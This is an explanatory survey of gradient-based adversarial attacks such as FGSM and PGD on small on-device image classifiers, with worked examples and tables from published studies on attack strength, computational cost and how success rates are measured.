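# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on lightweight classifiers: strength, cost and success rate

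## Adversarial perturbations, small classifiers and the units of attack cost

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Most of this research is on image classification, where the change is often too faint for a person to notice. A gradient-based attack differentiates a measure of the classifier's error with respect to the pixels, then moves the pixels in a direction that increases the error. Attacks range from one such step to thousands, and they differ in how often they succeed, how small a change they find and how much computing they use.

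Lightweight classifiers are networks small enough to run on a phone or on a microcontroller, the single-chip computer inside a smart doorbell or a factory sensor. Running them on the device keeps private data there and avoids network delay. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on the security of on-device models. Roughly a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial attacks, but the review matched no defence papers to those attacks. This gap is probably due in part to how the reviewers selected papers, since *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) had already tested six defences on microcontroller-sized networks.

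### Logits, loss and two kinds of gradient

A classifier turns an image into one score per class, the logits, and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier gives to the true class y. The loss is close to zero when p_y is near one and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

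The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. When it is negative, the classifier is wrong. Suppose a network with three classes receives a photograph of a cat and produces logits of 4.0 for cat, 3.0 for dog and 0 for ship. The probability of cat is 0.72, the loss is 0.33 and the margin is 1.0. A perturbation then shifts the logits to 3.2, 3.5 and 0. The probability of cat falls to 0.42, the loss rises to 0.87 and the margin drops to −0.3, so the network predicts dog.

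Cross-entropy loss and margin usually move together, but an input with a high loss can still be classified correctly. With ten classes, a network can give the true class a probability of only 0.2 (a loss of 1.61) and still rank it first. An attack that maximises cross-entropy is therefore optimising a proxy for misclassification. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues), a benchmark of 102 attack implementations, lists both cross-entropy and differences between logits among the losses that most current attacks use.

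Training a network and attacking it both use gradients of the same loss. Training computes the gradient with respect to every weight and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and changes the input to raise the loss. For a 32×32 colour image, this input gradient has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries, one per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so training code can be adapted for an attack by changing a few lines.

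### How large a change, and which question the attack settles

A perturbation δ is a list of numbers, one per pixel value, and a norm measures its size as a single number. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the list, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²). The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel value. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size allowed under the norm the evaluator has chosen.

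Papers in this literature often use a budget of 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. The denominator is 255 because image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. On the original scale, an attack with this budget can change each value by at most 8, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. A value of 3 may rise to 11 but can fall only to 0, because the result has to remain a valid image. The limit applies separately to the red, green and blue values of every pixel.

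An L-infinity budget of 8/255 limits each pixel value separately, so the total perturbation can be large even though each change is small. If all 3,072 values of a 32×32 image move by the full 8/255, the perturbation has an L2 length of 1.74. In a 96×96 image, with 27,648 values, the same budget permits an L2 length of 5.22. An L2 budget of 1 instead limits the total perturbation, which allows an attacker to take one pixel value from 0 to 255 or to move all 3,072 values by between four and five levels each. Results in one norm don't convert into results in the other.

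There are two ways to put the attacker's problem. A fixed-budget attack looks for the worst error within ε:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes any error at all:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to margin(x + δ) < 0

In both the fixed-budget and minimum-norm versions, x + δ must stay within the valid pixel range. The fixed-budget version determines whether the attack succeeds on each image at one chosen ε. The minimum-norm version gives a distance for each image, and sorting these distances gives the success rate at every budget, which researchers plot as a robustness evaluation curve. A fixed-budget attack can also produce distances if it is rerun with larger and smaller budgets until it only just succeeds, but the extra runs take more computation. Cinà and colleagues did this to rank both types of attack together.

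### What the attacker can see

Everything above assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the weights needed to compute gradients. For small integer networks, Costa and Pinto define this as knowledge of the architecture and parameters, including the scaling factors that convert the stored integers back into real numbers. They call access to only the class probabilities gray-box and access to only the predicted label black-box. Many other papers use "black-box" for both, so "scores only" and "labels only" are safer terms.

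An attacker who can't compute the gradient needs many more runs of the network. One who sees scores could estimate the gradient by nudging each of 3,072 pixel values up and then down and recording how the scores change, which takes 6,144 runs for one estimate. A white-box attacker gets the exact gradient from one forward and one backward pass. Practical score-based attacks need far fewer runs than nudging every pixel value, but they still work with poorer information than the exact gradient. An attacker who sees only labels usually learns nothing from a nudge, because a tiny change seldom alters the label unless the image is already at the edge of its class.

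A transfer attack does not need the target's gradients, because the attacker computes adversarial examples on a surrogate model whose gradients are available and then presents them to the target. Costa and Pinto used full-precision networks as surrogates for their integer versions, because the integer arithmetic on the microcontroller rules out an exact gradient.

White-box access is a more realistic assumption for a mobile device than it may seem, because the model file is on the device and people do extract such files. About a quarter of the attack papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues surveyed concern the theft of intellectual property. Evaluators also assume white-box access because they want to know what the classifier withstands when the attacker has every advantage, and because the weights may not stay secret.

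### One attack, two success rates

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An attack with a stated budget then causes errors on 600 of those 900, leaving 300 correctly labeled.

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right before an attack and 300 right under attack. Its robust accuracy, the share of all test images it still gets right under attack, is 30%. The attack success rate depends on the denominator. It is 600 of 900, or 66.7%, if only the images the classifier initially got right are counted. It is 700 of 1,000, or 70%, if all images are counted and the 100 initial mistakes are included as successes that required no perturbation. Cinà and colleagues count all inputs, so robust accuracy is exactly one minus their success rate. Subtracting the 66.7% rate from one would give 33.3%, which is not the robust accuracy.

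The difference matters more for small networks because they tend to make more mistakes on clean images. If a smaller classifier labels 800 of the same 1,000 images correctly and loses 500 of them to the attack, it also ends with 300 correct images and a robust accuracy of 30%. Its success rate over initially correct images, however, is 62.5%, which makes it look more robust than the first classifier only because it misclassified more images before the attack. Comparing success rates across papers therefore requires knowing the denominator of each.

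Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it. This attack failed on the 300 surviving images, but a better one might find adversarial examples within the budget for some of them, so 30% is an upper limit on the share of images that are safe.

### Passes, iterations and seconds

Nearly all the computation in a gradient-based attack is forward and backward passes through the network. A forward pass computes the logits from the image, and a backward pass carries the gradient of the loss back through the same layers to the pixels. For a convolutional layer, computing the gradient with respect to the input takes about as many multiplications as the forward computation. (Training takes more computation per step because it also computes the weight gradients.) The arithmetic between passes, such as clipping pixels to the perturbation budget, is trivial by comparison, so the number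 of passes is a reasonable measure of the attacker's effort.

Cinà and colleagues applied this measure by wrapping each target model in code that counted forward and backward passes and stopped the attack when the two totaled 2,000 for an image. An attack that makes one pass of each kind per step can therefore run for at most 1,000 steps.

Papers more often report iterations, but the amount of computation in an iteration varies widely. Some attacks restart several times from different points or run repeatedly to tune an internal setting. Even the same algorithm can need different amounts of computation in different implementations. Against networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, the L2 version of the DeepFool attack used 256 forward and 255 backward passes in the Foolbox library. In the ART library, it used 269 forward and 1,341 backward passes, a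 difference that comparing iterations would mostly have hidden.

Measuring attacks in seconds is no more reliable. In the same benchmark, PGD in the AdvLib library made 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes in 281.8 seconds, while BIM in Foolbox, a closely related iterative attack, made 999 and 989 in 692.3 seconds on the same type of graphics processor. Differences in the code presumably explain much of the gap, though other people's jobs on the shared cluster may have contributed.

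Pass counts are a fair way to compare attacks on one network, but a pass through a large network takes far more computation than a pass through a small one. Comparing attacks across networks therefore requires measuring the arithmetic in each pass, usually in multiply-accumulates (one multiplication plus one addition to a running total).

### What makes a classifier small

Memory limits the size of a classifier on a small device. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares a Samsung Galaxy S24 phone, which has 8 GB of memory and a 3.2 GHz processor, with the NUCLEO-L4R5ZI microcontroller board, which has 640 KB of memory, 2 MB of storage and a 120 MHz clock. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2022) measures four boards with between 128 and 384 KB of working memory and 1 MB of flash storage. Flash holds the weights,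 while working memory holds the activations, which are the intermediate results that pass from one layer to the next. Microcontroller software nearly always stores each weight as an 8-bit integer, which takes one byte instead of the four needed for the usual 32-bit number.

Designers also reduce arithmetic by changing the layers themselves. An ordinary convolution slides a small window, typically 3×3, across the image and mixes all input channels into every output channel at each position. With a K×K window, C input channels and D output channels, this takes K² × C × D multiply-accumulates per position. Google's MobileNet networks split the operation into two steps, together called a depthwise-separable convolution. A depthwise convolution first filters each channel separately, which takes K² × C multiply-accumulates, and a 1×1 convolution then mixes the channels, which takes C × D. The total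 is 1/D + 1/K² of the ordinary layer's count. For a 3×3 window and 64 channels in and out, the count falls nearly eightfold, from 36,864 to 4,672 per position, and the number of weights falls by the same factor.

Two small networks appear often in the research on microcontrollers. Both come from MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark for very low-power hardware that more than 50 organisations helped to build. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Reddi and colleagues, 2021) describes it. ResNet-8 sorts CIFAR-10 images into their ten classes. It is a cut-down residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its own input. The other network decides whether a picture contains a person, a task known as visual wake words. It is a MobileNetV1 with a quarter of the standard number of channels in each layer and 13 depthwise-separable convolutions. Costa and Pinto label their network for this task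 DS-CNN. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* for version 1.3, which now cover five tasks, still list a ResNet and a MobileNet as the image models.

The table also includes parameter and operation counts from *EdgeMark* (2025), which tests software tools for microcontrollers, and memory measurements from *MLonMCU* (van Kempen, Stahl and colleagues, 2023).

| | ResNet-8 | MobileNetV1, quarter width | Source |
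|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 32×32, colour | 96×96, colour | Costa and Pinto |
| Parameters | 78,666 | 221,794 | *EdgeMark* |
| Multiply-accumulates per forward pass | 12.56 million | 7.61 million | *EdgeMark* |
| Model file | 96 KB | 325 KB | Banbury and colleagues |
| Working memory, TensorFlow Lite Micro | 69 kB | 337 kB | van Kempen and colleagues |
| Accuracy the benchmark requires | 85% | 80% | Banbury and colleagues |

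ResNet-8 has about a third of the parameters but needs 65% more arithmetic, because its ordinary convolutions reuse each weight at many positions. A model that takes less storage can therefore take more computation to attack. Running time on a microcontroller also depends on more than the number of operations. Zhang and colleagues timed two layers of a person detector, one with twice the multiply-accumulates of the other. The layer with more operations took only 53 to 69% as long, depending on the board, because the other layer had too few input channels for the library's fast matrix routine.

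The figures in the working-memory row may be unreliable. Van Kempen and colleagues reported between 58 kB and about 1 MB for ResNet-8 by changing only the software that runs it. For visual wake words, *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (2020) reports a total of 81.79 kB for a reference model, far below the table's 337 kB, though possibly for a different variant of the network.

### Who pays for the attack

The device does hardly any of this computation. An evaluator or attacker normally computes the perturbation beforehand on a workstation with a graphics processor, using a copy of the model or a surrogate. This takes little compute when the network is small. A thousand steps against ResNet-8, with one forward and one backward pass each, take roughly 25 billion multiply-accumulates per image.

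The same job would be very slow on the microcontroller. Van Kempen and colleagues counted 687 million instructions for one forward pass of ResNet-8 with the standard TensorFlow Lite Micro routines. At 120 MHz and one instruction per clock cycle, that takes nearly six seconds, so a thousand forward passes would take about an hour and a half. Optimised routines help a good deal (Zhang and colleagues measured a tenfold gain on a small speech model), but such runtimes are built for prediction and have no backward pass.

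The attacker still has to get the altered pixels to the network. Costa and Pinto consider only changes to the digital image, not tampering with the sensor. Huckelberry and colleagues, who mostly assume physical access to the device, rate adversarial examples 4.2 out of 10, or medium, on a standard severity scale for security flaws. The microcontroller runs one forward pass on the altered image, regardless of how many steps the attacker took to make it.

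## Single-step attacks

The gradient-based attack that requires the least computation takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM). They wanted a method fast enough to use on training images during training, since earlier work had found adversarial examples by solving a computationally intensive optimisation problem for each image.

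### Deriving the step

Close to an image x, a linear approximation gives the loss after a small change δ:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + d₁δ₁ + d₂δ₂ + … + dₙδₙ

Here dᵢ is the entry of the input gradient for pixel value i. The attacker can't alter L(x, y), so the task is to make the sum as large as possible. Because an L-infinity budget limits each δᵢ separately, the attacker can maximise each term on its own. The best choice is +ε where dᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative:

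x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Under the approximation, the loss rises by ε(|d₁| + … + |dₙ|). A pixel with a tiny gradient entry moves just as far as one with a large entry, because moving it that far does not increase the perturbation's size under this norm. The attacker then clips any value outside the valid pixel range.

Under an L2 budget the pixels share one allowance, and the best step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε:

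x_adv = x + ε · ∇ₓL(x, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂

Pixels with larger gradient entries now move further, and the predicted rise is ε‖∇ₓL‖₂.

Goodfellow and his co-authors also used the L-infinity result to explain why adversarial examples exist. If a linear score has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the sign step changes the score by εmn. This change grows with the number of inputs, although no single input moves by more than ε. A 96×96 image has nine times as many values as a 32×32 image, so with the same ε and average weight magnitude, the score changes nine times as much.

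### A linear example

For example, a two-class model with two inputs might have the margin g(x) = w·x + b, where w = (3, −4). At the starting point g = 1, so the model classifies it correctly. To raise the loss, the sign step lowers the margin. It subtracts ε from the first input and adds ε to the second, which reduces the margin by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε.

With ε = 0.1, the margin falls from 1 to 0.3 and the attack fails. With ε = 0.15, it falls to −0.05 and the attack succeeds. The margin reaches zero at ε = 1/7, or about 0.143, so the attack succeeds with any L-infinity budget above that value and fails with any below it.

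In the L2 norm, w has length 5, so the threshold is 1/5, and the step (−0.12, 0.16) reaches it. This step is slightly shorter than the sign step at its own threshold (0.200 against 0.202 in Euclidean length), but it changes one coordinate by 0.16, which exceeds an L-infinity budget of 0.143.

### Cost, and the trouble with curves

FGSM needs one forward pass and one backward pass per image. On ResNet-8, the two passes together take about 25 million multiply-accumulates. Checking whether the attack succeeded takes one more forward pass.

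For a two-class linear model such as logistic regression, no attack within ε can do more damage than the single step, because the gradient of the margin is w everywhere and the best direction never changes. This does not always hold for linear models with three or more classes. Their cross-entropy gradient mixes the weights of all the rival classes, so its signs may differ from those that would push the image most quickly towards any one of them.

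In a deep network, the gradient changes along the FGSM step. Suppose the margin after a step of size t in the FGSM direction is 1 − 14t + 40t². The slope at the start is −14, so the linear approximation predicts an error at any step above 0.071. The true margin is negative only between 0.10 and 0.25, and at 0.30 it is back up to 0.4. An attacker with a budget of 0.30 who takes the full step fails, although a step of 0.175 in the same direction would have worked. According to *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), FGSM's main limitation is that its fixed step leaves the points inside the budget unexplored.

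This overshooting also occurs in real networks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, using a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class the network considers least likely. Accuracy was 27.2% when each pixel value moved by 8 levels out of 255, and 29.5% when it moved by 16. A larger budget still allows every smaller change, so it can't make the best attack worse. The single step must therefore have missed adversarial examples within the larger budget. *SORA* (2026) describes a similar non-monotonic pattern under FGSM at small budgets and attributes it to smooth curvature near the clean image.

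*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) also found direct evidence against the linear explanation. In the networks it examined, which were made up of many linear pieces, an image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces. The networks were also markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. This undermines the theory more than the attack, since a step that crosses many pieces still succeeds if their slopes mostly agree.

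### Starting from a random point

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found sharp curvature close to the data points, especially in networks that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples generated afresh as the model learns) with single-step attacks. Their remedy was to move a short random distance before computing the gradient:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

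x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓL(x′, y))

The attack still computes only one gradient, and the random move and the gradient step together stay within ε. On ImageNet, with ε = 16/256 and half of it spent on the random move, the least-likely-class version raised the error rate of an ordinary Inception v3 from 69.6% to 80.0%, and that of an adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random move reached only 58.3% on the adversarially trained network, so its gradient at the clean image was a worse first step than a random direction.

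However, the random move uses up budget, most of which is wasted on a linear model. In the example above with ε = 0.15, using half the budget on a random move leaves 0.075 for the gradient step, which lowers the margin by 0.525. The attack then succeeds for only one of the four possible random directions, while plain FGSM always succeeds. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) found plain FGSM stronger than both the random-start and least-likely-class variants, on both normally and adversarially trained networks. The benefit of the random move seems to depend on how curved the network is near its data.

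Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, used a different random start, drawing each δᵢ uniformly between −ε and ε. They then took a sign step of size α and clipped the result to the same range. With α = ε, a pixel whose random start is opposite to the step direction ends up short of the limit, and the average final change is 0.75ε in the direction of the step. Raising α to 1.25ε increases the average to about 0.86ε. They designed this version for training, where it can prevent a collapse known as catastrophic overfitting.

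### Label leaking

FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and a network can learn to exploit this. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 on a mixture of clean and FGSM images. It correctly classified 76.6% of clean test images and between 86.2% and 88.7% of those attacked with FGSM, depending on the perturbation budget, so the attack apparently made the images easier to classify.

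Kurakin and colleagues called this effect label leaking. A single sign step changes the image in a simple, predictable way, and the true label determines its direction, so the network learns to infer the label from the pattern of changes. By their definition, a label has leaked when the network correctly classifies the image built with the true label but misclassifies the version built without it.

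Their recommended fix is to compute the step from the label the network predicts. This changes the attack only on images the network initially got wrong, because for the rest the predicted and true labels are the same. At the 88.7% setting, at least 12.1% of the test images must have gone from wrong to right under attack, and an evaluator who attacks only correctly classified images would miss them.

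Training and testing with the least-likely-class step also eliminated the leaking. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 72.0 to 73.4% under attack. On the small digit classifier from the 2014 work, leaking affected only 79 of 10,000 test images, which is probably why nobody had noticed it.

Gradient masking may be part of the explanation, alongside recognition of the pattern. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports accuracy above the clean level even when the attack had no access to the true labels. Its analysis of gradient correlations suggests that, after single-step training, a small step along the clean image's gradient can lower the loss rather than raise it. In that case, training has made the gradient a poor guide for the attack, and the network could classify the images correctly without decoding the perturbation. Consistent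 with this, Tramèr and colleagues found that single-step perturbations computed on an ordinary Inception v3 caused a 39.2% error rate on an undefended Inception v4, while those computed on an adversarially trained Inception v3 caused only 31.1%. Inception v4 had not learned to recognise these perturbations, so the lower error rate suggests that the perturbations themselves were weaker.

### The success rates of 2014, and what became of them

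In the original results, the attack looked almost completely successful. Goodfellow and colleagues tested several models on MNIST, which contains small grey images of handwritten digits, and one on CIFAR-10. The maxout networks in the table have units that output the largest of several linear functions. The error rates cover all the attacked images, including any that the model would have misclassified without the attack.

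| Model | Data | L-infinity budget | Error rate under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% |
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% |

The MNIST budget allows each pixel to change by up to 64 levels out of 255, eight times the 8/255 now common for colour photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, so people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed values with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it doesn't translate directly into pixel levels.

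FGSM was less successful on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues report that the network's error rate under FGSM stayed between 63 and 69% as the budget rose from 2 to 32 levels, while an iterative version of the least-likely-class attack fooled the network more than 99% of the time.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, says researchers should never use FGSM as their only attack. FGSM's inventors meant it to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, and many defences that block almost all FGSM attacks fail against stronger ones. FGSM is still useful as a sanity check, because an iterative attack that does worse than a single step probably has a fault. Single-step attacks are also useful in training, where *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) found carefully designed single-step methods competitive with multi-step ones.

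In some recent results, FGSM again appears to succeed nearly 100% of the time on networks small enough to run on phones. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 90.8% on MobileNetV2 and 100% on EfficientNetB0 with a budget of 0.001, on images the networks had classified correctly. The paper scales pixels from −1 to 1, so this budget is about an eighth of one pixel level, and rounding the image to whole levels would erase it. It also reports that every adversarial example transferred between MobileNetV2 and the much larger ResNet50, at every budget. An error in scaling the images could produce figures like these, so they are weak evidence that small networks are this fragile.

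FGSM compares better with iterative attacks when its examples are transferred to another model. Kurakin and colleagues took images that fooled one Inception v3 and tested them on another with different initial weights. At a perturbation budget of 16 levels, 56% of the FGSM images also fooled the second network, against 46% for the basic iterative attack. That comparison favors FGSM because it excludes images that failed on the first network, where FGSM fails more often. Over all the attacked images, the second network's error rates were nearly equal, at 52% for FGSM and 51% for the iterative attack. In malware detection, *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) found that FGSM examples transferred from a neural network to a random forest more often than those of PGD, an iterative attack. The best transfer rates were 52.89% for FGSM and 45.19% for PGD. PGD's perturbations were 21.4%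 smaller on average, which may account for part of the gap.

### Image filters in place of gradients

In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) tried to avoid computing a gradient for each image. They started from the observation that maps of the pixels a network relies on look much like the output of an edge detector. If edges resemble gradients, an ordinary image filter might replace the backward pass.

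Their simplest attack runs the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, over the image and subtracts a multiple of the result. It needs no access to any model. Subtracting random noise of the same overall strength worked better on VGG-13, equally well on ResNet-50 and slightly worse on Inception-V3.

The stronger attack trains a 3×3 filter for each colour channel, 27 weights in all, so that adding the filtered image to the original raises the network's loss. Training requires gradients and white-box access, and uses up to 3,000 images and 25 passes. Afterwards the filter stays fixed and the attacker no longer needs the model. On VGG-13, a filter trained on only 100 images had a 56% success rate, compared with 27% for the Sobel attack.

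Applying a learned filter to a 32×32 colour image takes about 28,000 multiply-accumulates, roughly a nine-hundredth of the computation FGSM needs against ResNet-8. But training the filter takes 75,000 forward and backward passes, enough to run FGSM on 75,000 images. Warnecke and Rieck tested on 5,000 images, for which FGSM would have needed far less computation overall. The filter's lower computation per image therefore benefits only an attacker who has very many images to alter or who loses access to the model after training.

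The filters have a lower success rate than FGSM, even though they change the image much more. Warnecke and Rieck report success rates for 3×3 filters of 30 to 80% in their abstract and 45 to 94% in their introduction. Both ranges are for perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 25 pixel levels, three times the maximum for FGSM with a budget of 8. They did not run FGSM themselves, but Kurakin and colleagues' undefended Inception v3 had an error rate of 62% under FGSM at 8 levels, and the filters did worst on Inception. The two studies used different test images and defined success differently, since Warnecke and Rieck count any change in the predicted class, even from a wrong answer to the right one.

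The filters transfer well at that strength. A filter trained on another network achieved between 69% and 102% of the success rate of a filter trained on the target itself. With weaker perturbations, the lowest figure was 50%, and 39% of the successful attacks using a filter trained on ResNet-50 led the network to classify the image as "window screen", presumably because the filter leaves a fine mesh over the picture.

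## Iterative projected attacks

FGSM fails when the gradient at the clean image poorly predicts the loss further away. An iterative attack takes a shorter step, computes a new gradient there, and steps again. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed it as roughly the strongest attack possible using gradients alone, and it is still the usual baseline. Despite its name, PGD increases the loss, because it performs descent on the loss with its sign reversed.

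### The algorithm

Besides the budget ε, the attacker chooses a step size α and a number of steps T. With an L-infinity budget, the attack on an image x with true label y runs as follows:

1. Add a separate random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value, and clip the result to the valid pixel range.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, with one forward and one backward pass.
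3. Move each pixel value by α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Project the result onto the budget: set any value more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value, and clip to the valid range again.
5. Repeat from step 2 until T steps are complete.

Steps 2 to 4 make up one update, where Π stands for the projection:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)))

Under an L-infinity budget, the projection clips each pixel value to within the budget of its original value. If a pixel was originally 120 and the budget is 8 levels, a step of 2 from 127 takes it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. Under an L2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient itself, scaled to length α. If the whole perturbation is then longer than ε, the projection scales it down to length ε.

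PGD with T steps takes T times the computation of FGSM. Twenty steps against ResNet-8 come to about 500 million multiply-accumulates per image.

### One step fails, three succeed

Take a model with two inputs and the margin

m = 0.5 − x₁ − 0.1x₂ + x₁x₂

The attack starts at the origin, where the margin is 0.5, and may change each input by up to 1. Because of the last term, the effect of each input depends on the value of the other. The slope of the margin is −1 + x₂ along x₁ and −0.1 + x₁ along x₂.

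At the origin both slopes are negative, so FGSM raises both inputs by 1 and reaches (1, 1). The margin there is 0.4, so the attack fails. A shorter step in the same direction would also fail, because the margin at (t, t) is 0.5 − 1.1t + t², which never falls below about 0.2. An attack that starts in this direction has to change direction to succeed.

PGD with a step of 0.25, started at the origin to keep the arithmetic simple, does turn:

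| Gradients computed | Point reached | Margin | Slope along x₁ | Slope along x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.29 | −0.75 | 0.15 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 | (0.75, −0.25) | −0.41 | −1.25 | 0.65 |

The slope along x₂ changes sign once x₁ passes 0.1, so the attack moves x₂ back down from the second step on. The second step reaches (0.5, 0), where the two classes tie, and the third causes an error, using three times as many passes as FGSM. If the attack continues, x₁ reaches its limit at the fourth step and the projection holds it there. At the sixth step the attack reaches (1, −1), where the margin is −1.4, the lowest value within the budget.

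### The Basic Iterative Method and momentum

The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) is PGD without the random start. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced it in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, a year before PGD. They moved each pixel value by one level out of 255 per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, where ε is the largest change allowed to a pixel value. That gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, enough for a pixel to reach the limit with a few steps to spare. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, BIM lowered Inception v3's accuracy more than FGSM did for ε below 48, but it stopped improving at larger values.

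Other papers call this method iterative FGSM, and the definitions vary slightly. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes PGD as iterative FGSM with a random start and added clipping, although the 2016 version already clipped after every step. Some implementations set α = ε/T instead, so that the attack can't leave the budget and needs no projection. A pixel then reaches the edge of the budget only if it moves in the same direction at every step. In the example above, four steps of 0.25 end at (1, −0.5) because the first step moved x₂ in the wrong direction.

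Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, changed the direction of the step. Their attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running sum g of past gradients and follows its sign:

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇ₓL(x_t, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1})

The momentum version of iterative FGSM divides each step's gradient by the sum of its absolute entries before adding it to a running total, so that one step with an unusually large gradient does not dominate. The factor μ sets how much of the previous total carries over to the next step, and μ = 0 gives iterative FGSM. With μ = 1, a pixel whose scaled gradient entries have been 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 still increases at the third step, because the entries add up to 0.4. A later variant uses Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient at the point the image would reach by following the accumulated momentum.

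Dong and colleagues computed adversarial examples on an ordinary Inception v3 and tested them on that network and others. Their definition excludes images that the network already misclassified.

| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Iterative FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 7.5% |
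| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 15.1% |

The white-box success rate was already at its ceiling, so momentum could not raise it, but momentum at least doubled the iterative attack's success rate on each of the other networks. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting. They argue that plain iteration settles into a local maximum specific to the surrogate model, while the running sum of gradients carries the image past it. An attacker who has only a surrogate therefore has good reason to add momentum, which requires no extra passes through the network.

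### Choosing the step size

If the step is too small, the attack uses only part of its budget. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) found that some standard step sizes never brought PGD to the edge of the budget, so the effective budget was well below the stated one. In the two-input example, a step of 0.04 first succeeds at the eleventh attempt, so an evaluator who stopped after ten would record the input as robust.

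A random start can increase the distance that the steps must cover, because a pixel that begins at −ε may have to travel 2ε to reach +ε. Mądry and colleagues' seven-step attack on CIFAR-10 used steps of 2 intensity levels with a budget of 8, so a pixel that started at −8 could get no further than +6.

If the step is too large, the attack jumps back and forth over the point where the loss is highest. Suppose the loss along one pixel's axis peaks at 0.1 and the step is 0.25. Starting from 0, the pixel alternates between 0.25 and 0 until the attack ends. But large steps sometimes work. In the two-input example, a step of 1 reaches (1, 0) on the second attempt, with a margin of −0.5.

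Many evaluators set the step size to a quarter of the perturbation budget ε. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 defended networks, and ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. But the best step size depends on the network and the budget, and *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) retuned it for every ε it tested. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, instead drew the step size at random and reported better results than ordinary PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with no extra computation.

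### More steps and more restarts

A restart runs the whole attack again from a new random point, and an image counts as misclassified if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of steps and restarts on two adversarially trained networks. The table gives the networks' robust accuracy over all test images.

| Attack | Gradients per image | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
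| None | 0 | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 7 | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% | – |
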